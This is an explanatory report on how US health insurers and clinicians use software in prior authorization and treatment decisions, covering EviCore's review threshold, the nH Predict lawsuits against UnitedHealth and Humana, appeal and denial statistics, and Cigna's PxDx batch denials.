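# AI in insurance claims and treatment suggestions: how much human review remains and what safeguards apply

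## How claims and treatments are decided, and where a person can take part

Health insurers and clinicians both use software to help decide which treatment a patient gets. Insurers' programs read coverage requests, approve some and pass the rest to staff. Clinicians' programs suggest treatments based on the patient's record, and in the US state of Utah one program renews prescriptions. In each case it matters how much of the work people still do and what protects the patient when the software is wrong. Most of the public record comes from the United States, where private companies run much of the insurance system and lawsuits and state laws have revealed some of their methods.

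American insurers decide whether to pay for many scans, operations, drugs and rehabilitation stays before the care takes place, a process called prior authorization. They usually ask whether the care is medically necessary, meaning that the patient needs it under the plan's terms and accepted clinical standards. Insurers also check medical necessity during a hospital stay and after treatment, and the three checks together are commonly called utilization review, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group.

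Insurers do this to save money and, they say, to protect patients from useless or harmful care. Estimates of wasteful US health spending range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some studies of prior authorization find lower costs with no loss of quality, while others find harm to patients. In 2022, federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over) had wrongly refused some requests.

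### One request, step by step

When a doctor orders an MRI scan of the lower back, the office staff check whether the patient's plan requires authorization for it. If it does, they collect the clinic notes and send a request to the insurer, or to a contractor such as EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for plans covering about 100 million people. Software can already fill in the form, compare the request with the insurer's policy and predict whether it will be approved. In one case study that MACPAC cites, generative AI cut the time needed to draft a request letter for orthopaedic surgery from an hour or two to ten minutes.

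The insurer then has to turn the request, which may arrive by fax, into data. One insurer uses software from a vendor, Cohere, that converts documents into structured data, separates blocks of text by meaning and pulls out clinical facts such as the reason for the scan. This description comes from the insurer's answers in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a 2025 report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators.

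The software makes the first decision by comparing those facts with the insurer's criteria, or by computing how likely the request is to meet them. It either approves the scan at once or sends the request on. An approval ends the process and doesn't require anyone at the insurer to look at the request. Vendors have reported median approval times of 29 seconds in some cases.

A request that needs further review usually goes to a nurse, who checks the notes against the guideline for back scans. Software may have already marked the relevant passages or summarised the chart. If the nurse cannot approve the request, a physician working for the insurer takes over and may approve the scan, approve less than the doctor asked for, request more documents or refuse. The ordering doctor can often argue the case to that physician in a call known as a peer-to-peer review.

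When an insurer refuses or reduces coverage on grounds of medical necessity, the decision is called an adverse determination. Insurers also refuse coverage on administrative grounds, because the plan excludes the service, the provider is outside the network or the form is incomplete. In both cases the insurer sends a denial letter, which a language model can draft. Federal rules that take effect in 2026 and 2027 require Medicaid, Medicare Advantage and some other plans to give the provider the specific reason for a denial. The same rules cut the time limit for a decision in privately managed Medicaid plans from 14 days to 7.

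The patient or the doctor can appeal to the insurer, and AI tools now write appeal letters too. If the insurer still refuses, a privately insured patient can ask for external review by an organisation independent of the plan. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal procedures. These appeals and reviews happen only if someone requests them, and doctors sometimes stop trying. In 2024, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica investigated EviCore with the Capitol Forum and described the case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man whose heart was pumping poorly. EviCore twice refused a catheter examination of his arteries. His doctor gave up on it and ordered a cheaper stress test, which EviCore approved. Cupp died of a cardiac arrest the day after that test. Of four cardiology experts the reporters consulted, three thought the catheter examination was appropriate and one would have started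 with the stress test.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work across the whole chain: the provider's request, the insurer's review from intake to determination, and the care of patients with long-term needs. The agents were given 75 tasks in a simulator of 20 healthcare programs, with a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of all tasks and 41.3% of the insurer-review tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures describe only the spring of 2026. Most of the software that insurers described to the regulators handled single steps, with staff in between.

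### Rules, predictions and language models

"AI" here covers several techniques that fail in different ways. A fixed rule is an if-then statement written by a person, such as "if the notes show six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement, approve the scan." A reviewer can read the rule and challenge it. But the rule stays the same when medical knowledge changes, and an outdated rule does the same harm whether a program or a nurse applies it. A 2018 federal audit obtained by ProPublica found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date.

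Statistical prediction starts from past cases. Cohere's software, for instance, looks for patterns between patients' characteristics and the authorizations that clinicians reviewed earlier. It then estimates the probability that each new request meets the test of medical necessity, and approves the request if the probability passes a preset threshold. This score is an estimate of what earlier reviewers would have done, so if they were too strict with some group of patients, the model will tend to be too strict as well. nH Predict, the tool at issue in lawsuits over rehabilitation stays, is also a predictive program.

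Language models read and write free text, so insurers use them, or plan to use them, to summarise charts and draft letters. Their typical errors are harder to spot, because a summary can read well even when it omits a decisive finding or includes one that is not in the record. A single product may combine all of these methods, with a language model extracting the facts, a rule testing them, and a predictive score handling cases the rule does not settle.

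### Automatic approval and routing

In July 2026 UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have said the same, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. The states and Medicaid plans that MACPAC interviewed also said that a human reviews every denial. These statements may well be true for decisions about medical necessity. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review such denials, but the pledge is voluntary and does not cover administrative refusals.

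A program that can only approve requests or refer them for review still influences denials, because it determines which requests are reviewed. EviCore's algorithm can approve a request, but only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees told ProPublica that the company could adjust how many requests went to review, and that insiders called the mechanism "the dial". The algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, and EviCore could send reviewers all requests below 95% or only those below 75%.

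Suppose that 1,000 requests each score 85% and that the scores are accurate. The software approves all of them if the threshold is 75%, but if it is 95%, they all go to reviewers, who turn down about 150. The software denies nothing in either case. The lower threshold wastes money if those 150 scans were needless, and the higher one harms patients if they were needed.

Cigna, responding for EviCore, said that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care, and that the teams who develop them work separately from the reviewers. The account of the dial relies on former employees, most of them anonymous. ProPublica also found that EviCore had refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. The two figures are not directly comparable because EviCore handles specialised and expensive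 procedures. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any standard. He was troubled that EviCore keeps part of the money it saves under some contracts.

Insurers argue that automation gives a patient whose scan is plainly justified an answer in seconds and leaves nurses more time for harder requests. Even a critic, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that fully automated radiology requests to one national insurer come back within an hour, with a success rate of 92% by her company's count. Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has a side in the dispute. Insurers also argue that automation is more consistent, since a rule treats identical notes the same way whoever is on duty. A third argument is that AI helps detect fraud. Of the 76 insurers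 in the NAIC survey that sell individual policies, 22 already use AI to refer suspicious claims for investigation and 18 use it to fast-track claims that look clean. The case for automation also rests on the case for prior authorization itself, which Evernorth's *How prior authorization brings value to patients and their health plans* (2024), a statement from EviCore's parent company, presents as a way to get patients the right care.

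Sutter complains that doctors cannot see what sends a request to review. They can add more clinical detail in the hope of avoiding a delay, or send the standard file and risk one. She wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates (the share of appealed denials that are reversed) separately for requests that software routed to reviewers and those it did not. Those numbers would do much to settle the argument over the dial, but most insurers do not publish them.

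Without them, people argue from weaker evidence. A 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, summarised in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), found that 61% of physicians were concerned that AI is increasing denials, but it did not measure denials themselves. Insurers claim that they have cut the services subject to prior authorization by 11% since their 2025 pledge. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organisation, objects that nearly all the reform activity concerns how prior authorization is carried out and neglects whether it is effective.

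Denial rates miss some of EviCore's effect because they don't count requests that doctors never make. After Vermont's Medicaid programme had used EviCore for years, a 2019 presentation showed that requests for radiology scans had fallen by 16% and cardiology requests by 38% in little more than a year. Cigna attributes such drops to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests once they know the evidence, while doctors say their colleagues have grown tired of fighting for approval.

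### How many insurers use AI

The 84% figure that most accounts quote comes from the NAIC survey. Sixteen states sent questions to large health insurers in October 2024, with answers due in January 2025, and 78 of the 93 companies that replied said they used AI. The yes-or-no question in the NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024) was whether the company currently used AI or machine learning as the survey defined it, so a chatbot in the sales department was enough for a yes. The definition included some long-established statistical models but excluded scorecards that use fixed rules to map a customer's characteristics to a decision, so some automatic approval systems would not count.

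Among the 76 insurers that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in operation. Nine were using, planning or exploring it to review requests for denial, and 4 of those had it in operation. The survey report's summary states that 12% of companies "use" AI for denying prior authorizations, which is an overstatement because it counts all 9, and 5 of them were still at the research stage. Reviewing a request for denial is not the same as issuing the denial, but the 4 insurers' use of AI for this purpose still fits poorly with the industry's general assurance. The regulators' own memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives a similar pattern for small-employer plans, with 47 companies for approval and 7 for denial.

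The regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero and 21 were 5%. One company called the question badly worded and asked whether to measure the share by number of decisions or by their impact. That objection is fair, because one approval program can handle more requests than all the others together. Some answers also conflict. A table by department lists only 18 companies with AI in operation for prior authorization, but 29 reported it for approvals in the individual market alone. The survey covered ordinary medical and student policies but not Medicare Advantage, the market behind some of the best-known lawsuits.

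### From patient data to a treatment order

A treatment suggestion involves fewer steps. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. It uses the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results, current drugs, allergies and perhaps the notes from that day's visit. It compares these with guidelines or with past patients, and shows a warning, a recommended drug or a ranked list. The clinician accepts the advice, changes it or ignores it, and then signs the order.

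Often the advice concerns first-line treatment, the one guidelines recommend trying first. For rheumatoid arthritis that is usually methotrexate, an old and cheap drug. If it fails, the doctor may prescribe one of the much more expensive biological drugs. Under step therapy, the insurer pays for a second treatment only after the first has failed. One prescription can therefore pass through both the clinic's software and the insurer's. In the NAIC survey, 9 of the 76 insurers in the individual market were using AI to check whether patients had followed the steps. None was using it to choose which drugs the steps apply to.

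Patients receive a letter when an insurer denies a claim, and they have a right to appeal. But when a clinician follows bad advice from software, the prescription looks like any other, and the patient may never learn that software was involved. The patient's protection then depends mainly on the clinician noticing the mistake, which is why automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, matters so much in medicine.

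### Four levels of human involvement

"Human review" can mean anything from an hour with the record to a click. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Reads the record and decides, with or without the software's output | A physician reads the clinic notes and decides whether the back scan is necessary |
| Sign-off | Approves the software's recommendation before it takes effect, however briefly | A doctor signs a list of denials that software has prepared |
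| Exception review | Sees only the cases that the software escalates | A nurse receives the scan requests that software did not approve |
| After-the-fact review | Looks only on appeal, complaint or audit | A state examiner checks a sample of an insurer's old files |

One system can use several levels of human review. In the back scan example, the nurse does exception review, the physician who refuses the scan does full review or sign-off, and the scans that software approved immediately get after-the-fact review, if anyone checks them. After-the-fact review can be limited. When Connecticut's insurance department examined 196 EviCore files, it found more than 77 violations and fined the company $16,000.

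The usual terms blur these differences. MACPAC notes that people often use "human in the loop" for software that approves requests or refers them to a person. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) reserve that phrase for systems in which a person takes an active part in the decisions. They use "human on the loop" for software that handles most cases alone and hands over the ones it cannot manage. By these definitions, automatic approval is "human on the loop", although the industry calls it "human in the loop".

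Full review and sign-off are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because both end with a doctor's name on the decision. Gail Miller, a physician who joined EviCore in 2018 and left after nine months, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. Four minutes may be enough for a simple scan, but for a long hospital record it is closer to sign-off than full review. Cigna's PxDx system, through which doctors signed denials in batches, raises the same doubt about whether doctors fully reviewed the cases, on a much larger scale.

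## UnitedHealth and Humana: a predicted length of stay used to end rehabilitation coverage

Older patients are often too weak to go straight home from hospital after a fall or a stroke. Many spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and therapy. If the patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the insurer decides whether to pay for the admission and when to stop paying. UnitedHealthcare leaves much of this work to naviHealth, which its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020. Humana has used naviHealth since 2017.

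naviHealth's staff work with nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need. Patients and their families have sued both insurers, alleging that the estimate took the place of a doctor's judgement. UnitedHealth replies that the program guides care and that physicians decide every denial on medical grounds. Humana calls the claims against it false, as McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, reported.

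### From a patient's record to a notice

A care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist, runs the program for each patient and can do so while the patient is still in hospital. Senate investigators obtained a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict" to determine the best place for a patient to recover. The presentation appears in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

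nH Predict compares the patient with a database of about six million others and returns a number of days, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Suppose that 100 earlier patients resembled a woman with a broken hip and that their stays averaged 18 days. Perhaps 30 of them left within 10 days and 20 stayed for more than 30. An estimate of 18 days would help the facility plan her therapy, but it would be well off for half of these patients, and it can't show whether she is able to climb her own stairs on day 19.

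Like Cohere's software, nH Predict may carry over the strictness of past decisions. If some of those 100 patients went home on day 17 because their insurer stopped paying, their records would make 17 days look sufficient. naviHealth may correct for this, but outsiders cannot check, and a judge has refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the program's data, rules or source code.

During the stay, the coordinator keeps in touch with the facility and the family and can extend coverage. If the coordinator cannot establish that more care is necessary, they refer the case to a naviHealth medical director, who is a physician. If the medical director decides against the patient, the patient learns that payment will end through a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient can then appeal, leave, or stay at their own expense.

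Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family thought he still needed the care and paid for it for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which was filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the families named in the suit paid a total of around $220,000.

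The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict determined when these patients lost coverage. UnitedHealth has given them the names of the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases, so the dispute is largely about what those physicians did with the files.

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. The health news site STAT had reported in November 2023 that UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow the algorithm. No court has yet ruled on how managers applied the target.

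One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Since insurers cover these stays by the day, the 1 percent target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, could exceed the combined 1,000 days by 10. Two patients with bad infections might use up all 10 days. The coordinator would then have a reason to end other stays early, even if nobody told them to deny care.

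### UnitedHealth's account of the human role

UnitedHealth Group replied in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a February court filing that calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" for helping patients and care teams plan for future needs. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, with about 460 working on admission requests and 1,500 on continuing stays. They may approve care but not deny it. About 122 medical directors handle the cases coordinators refer, and the company says each patient's clinical information gets an individual review. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks.

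To qualify for Medicare coverage, a patient must, among other things, need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only an inpatient can get. A predicted number of days is not part of the test. UnitedHealth says that its physicians apply this test. Optum, a UnitedHealth division, also pointed out to the trade publication Becker's that naviHealth is not generative AI (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). That doesn't answer the plaintiffs, who object to letting any prediction replace a doctor.

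Both sides could be partly right, because a physician may sign every denial while the estimate still influences which files reach a physician and when. The company reports about 16 coordinators for each medical director, so most of the contact with patients and facilities happens before a physician is involved. The physician's part is exception review, which may be a full review or a quick sign-off. Knowing how long the medical directors spent on each file, and how often they let patients stay beyond the predicted date, would help show which it was.

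### What investigators found in the denial records

The Senate subcommittee collected more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It examined requests for post-acute care, which is care in a facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, when naviHealth began this work for the company.

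The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation in those years, and the pandemic had disrupted hospital discharges and admission rules. The overall post-acute figure also includes inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which give more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for long periods. naviHealth stated in a declaration in the Lokken case that it does not use nH Predict for either. The judge accepted this for the purposes of document requests because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it.

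Yet naviHealth's denial rates are highest in those settings. In June 2024 it refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If the declaration is accurate, naviHealth can deny care at these rates without nH Predict. The 2022 presentation complicates this a little because it describes coordinators using the program to help choose where a patient should go.

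Other documents show that in early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested an "Auto Authorization Model" that was supposed to speed up approvals. An internal committee's minutes recorded "faster handle times" but also more denials, reportedly because reviewers found evidence against the request that the original review had missed. The software may have helped reviewers make correct denials, or it may have drawn their attention to reasons for refusal. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed.

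CVS's papers show that the company calculated it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities. When it tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", it found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be denied. CVS and the other insurers in the inquiry said that their software could only approve requests, so the choice of model would affect how many requests went to human review, much as EviCore's dial does.

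There is less evidence about Humana, and the subcommittee could not establish how far the company used prediction or automation to deny requests. It found that Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of such care to reviewers. Such a rise could happen without an algorithm. The subcommittee's staff wrote that the data were troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

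In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) published newer figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The office examined June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers, which together cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

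The insurers denied 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21 of the appeals, which left roughly 100 denials in place.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, a figure that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put to the company in a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

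These are poor results for a first decision, but other companies get them too. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as everyone else's, the other companies' denials must have had a reversal rate of roughly nine in ten. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing, 12.9%, was also close to the average and little changed from 12.6% in 2022. Humana's more than doubled over the same period, from 6.3% to 13.5%, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

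Reversal rates were also high before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict. The American Hospital Association (2018), citing an earlier inspection, reported that between 2014 and 2016 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed. That figure covers every type of care and includes refusals to pay for care already given, so it is only a rough baseline.

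All of the inspectors' figures for 2024 concern admission, but the Lokken plaintiffs mainly complain that the insurer stops paying for patients who are already in a facility. In their July letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many coverage-ending notices it issues, how long patients have stayed by then, how many appeal successfully, and how soon those who win receive another notice. The answers would be much more informative about the use of nH Predict than the admission figures are.

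### Testing the "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first figure is the source of the repeated claim on social media that UnitedHealth used an AI with a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs suing Humana use the same two figures, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. Because the same pair is used against both companies, at least one of the figures probably doesn't come from either company's own records.

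Even if both figures are right, 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and an error rate would also have to cover denials that nobody appealed. The two rates can differ widely because patients appeal few Medicare Advantage denials. In 2022 the plans received more than 46 million requests and denied about 3.4 million, and patients appealed fewer than 10% of the denials, according to KFF figures that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cited. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports 3.2 million denials for 2023, with about 12% appealed and more than 80% of those reversed.

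At the 2023 rates, patients appeal 120 of every 1,000 denials, and the insurer reverses 96 and upholds 24. Nobody reviews the other 880 again. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.6% (96 denials), if all 880 were correct, to 97.6% (976 denials), if all 880 were wrong. The table applies the same calculation to the plaintiffs' figures and to the inspectors' figures for skilled nursing.

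| Figures used | Appealed, per 1,000 denials | Reversed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' allegation (0.2% appealed, 90% reversed) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2023 (12%, 80%) | 120 | 96 | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 (18%, 95%) | 180 | 171 | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The plaintiffs' 0.2% appeal rate may make the insurer's conduct look more shocking, but it also makes their 90% overturn rate weaker evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. With so few appeals, the overall error rate could be almost anything.

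Extrapolating from appeals assumes that the appealed cases resemble the rest, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A daughter who has the doctor's support and detailed records is more likely to appeal than one whose father has plainly recovered, which would make the overturn rate higher than the true error rate. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never file it, and others can't wait for an answer, so they go home or pay. Such cases would raise the true error rate relative to the overturn rate, and the totals don't show which effect is larger.

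The overall share of wrong denials would be 27% if 20% of the 880 unappealed denials were wrong, and 80% if 80% of them were. To find the actual share, an independent reviewer would have to read the records for a random sample of the unappealed denials. The federal inspectors who found wrongful refusals in 2022 had examined individual files, including refusals of post-acute care that traditional Medicare would have covered.

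Even the lower limits in the table assume that every reversal corrects a mistake. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, in which case the first reviewer may have judged the original file fairly. It may also reverse one because a dispute would cost more than a week of care. HHS OIG takes the harsher view that the near-total reversal of skilled nursing denials shows that insurers refused some patients necessary care. That is surely right, and a 95% reversal rate is hard to explain by missing paperwork unless the insurers' requests for it are badly flawed.

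None of these rates measures the accuracy of nH Predict, which would require comparing the number of days it predicts with the number each patient turned out to need. A program that predicts stays well on average could still contribute to many wrong denials if staff treated the average as a limit, and a poor program would do little harm if coordinators and physicians ignored it.

### What the Medicare Advantage rules allow

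The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened the rules for private plans in a 2023 regulation, parts of which took effect on January 1, 2024. A plan may now use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to confirm that care is medically necessary. It may apply its own criteria only where traditional Medicare's criteria are not fully established. Lokken's coverage ended before these rules applied.

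According to KFF's summary, the regulation and guidance that CMS issued in 2024 set two main conditions on insurers' use of software. An insurer may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that does not consider the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. An insurer may therefore still use nH Predict to plan a discharge, and it may let software approve care. But it may not stop paying on day 18 merely because the program predicted 18 days, since someone must first establish that the patient no longer needs the care.

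A quick sign-off may satisfy the rule, since a physician who agrees with the predicted date after a minute has arguably reviewed the denial. The Senate subcommittee's staff warned in 2024 that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even when the software can only approve requests. They recommended that CMS expand its rules on insurers' utilization management committees, which oversee review policies, to guard against undue influence on reviewers.

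Enforcement depends largely on CMS, which lacks the data to see where the problems are. In 2024 the Senate staff found that the figures insurers had to submit were not broken down by type of care, so a low overall average could hide a very high denial rate for rehabilitation. Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was more than 16 times its overall rate. The staff recommended that CMS collect figures by type of service and audit insurers whose denials rise sharply. In June 2026 the inspectors were still asking for similar data for each request, including which contractor handled it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspectors' three recommendations on skilled nursing denials.

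Patients can enforce the rules only one denial at a time. When a plan refuses prior authorization, the patient can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again or misses its deadline, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer that CMS hires. There are three more levels of appeal after that, the last before a federal judge. Winning an appeal gets the patient covered but does not require the insurer to change how it uses predictions for other patients.

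The Biden administration also proposed rules in 2024 on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them. A program that learns from past care can be biased. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care had cost less because they had less access to it. Predictions of length of stay could be biased in the same way if some groups of patients used to leave rehabilitation early for reasons other than recovery. No published test shows whether nH Predict has this flaw.

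### The two lawsuits

Federal law overrides most state-law claims about Medicare Advantage, so the plaintiffs in both cases first had to show that they could sue at all. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the state-law claims in the Lokken case because the Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract.

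The contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits, stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether any patient met Medicare's criteria. The judge later limited the contract claims to breaches of the terms in the Evidence of Coverage documents.

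This makes the case narrower than most accounts suggest. The plaintiffs could win if a program made decisions that UnitedHealth had promised to leave to people, even if those decisions were medically sound, and the company could win if physicians made them, even badly. The overturn rates are useful background, but they don't show whether a program or a physician made the decisions.

*Barrows v. Humana* began in federal court in western Kentucky in December 2023. Humana argued that the plaintiffs must first go through Medicare's own appeals. In April 2025 it added, in *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), that the plaintiffs had conceded that federal law blocked three of their claims. On August 15, 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the case proceed on claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith, according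 to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The surviving claims are broader than those in the Minnesota case because they include the allegation that Humana failed to tell members about the software. In May 2026, KFF described the lawsuits over claims algorithms as still moving through the courts.

In Minnesota the two sides have fought mainly over documents. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the named plaintiffs and ask for judgment if nH Predict had not replaced physicians in their cases, but the court refused. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on a long list of requests (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

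She ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies on skilled nursing claims from January 2017 onwards, more than two years before it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. The company also had to hand over documents about the program, including how it works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The order extended to the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict and to records of the savings the company expected from naviHealth in post-acute care.

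The judge ordered UnitedHealth to release records, dating back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. These may be the most useful records, because they should show whether the 1% target existed in the form reported and what happened to employees who missed it. UnitedHealth must also identify the medical directors and coordinators who took part in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had objected that naming everyone involved would mean identifying thousands of employees.

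The judge denied some requests, so UnitedHealth may withhold nH Predict's source code and underlying data, the medical guidelines on which the program relies, UnitedHealth's general financial results, and its policies for the two kinds of facility where it says it does not use the program. Without the code and data, the plaintiffs' experts will find it hard to test the predictions, but they can still examine how staff used them, which is closer to the question in the contract claims.

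The plaintiffs now want to recover the extra premium that members allegedly paid for a plan that promised decisions by clinicians. This theory would help them represent a large class, because they would not need to prove that each denial was wrong. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the request is more than a year late. HEALTH CARE un-covered mentions a new answer from UnitedHealth among the recent filings, which may mean the court has allowed the defence.

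No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians, or whether the plaintiffs may represent other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for class certification. It also sets a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027, more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer David Asp filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, which asked the court to replace another plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate. With that change, estates make up four of the eight named plaintiffs.

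## Cigna's PxDx: denials signed by doctors in batches

Reporters found in Cigna's internal records that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. It isn't publicly known how long naviHealth's physicians spend on each file. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. It compares codes on a bill for care the patient has already had, without making predictions or learning from past patients. The dispute is therefore mostly about what Cigna's doctors did after the software compared the codes.

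### From a bill to a signature

A doctor's bill carries a code for the procedure and at least one for the diagnosis. For some cheap tests and treatments, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it thinks justify them. The list for vitamin D blood tests has more than 200 diagnosis codes, according to Cigna's web page about the process. If the codes match, the software pays the bill. If they don't, it sets the claim aside for denial, and a Cigna medical director signs the denial electronically along with many others. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with the Capitol Forum in 2023. The doctor said 50 claims took about ten seconds.

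Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, built the system with his team. They had already built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare. Denying a claim usually involved a nurse and then a medical director, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small bills without reviewing them had been cheaper for Cigna.

In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna was then paying for the test in every case. An ordinary review would have cost more than $135, so the denials would save money only if nobody spent much time on them. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would create "a negative customer experience", but it added the test to the list.

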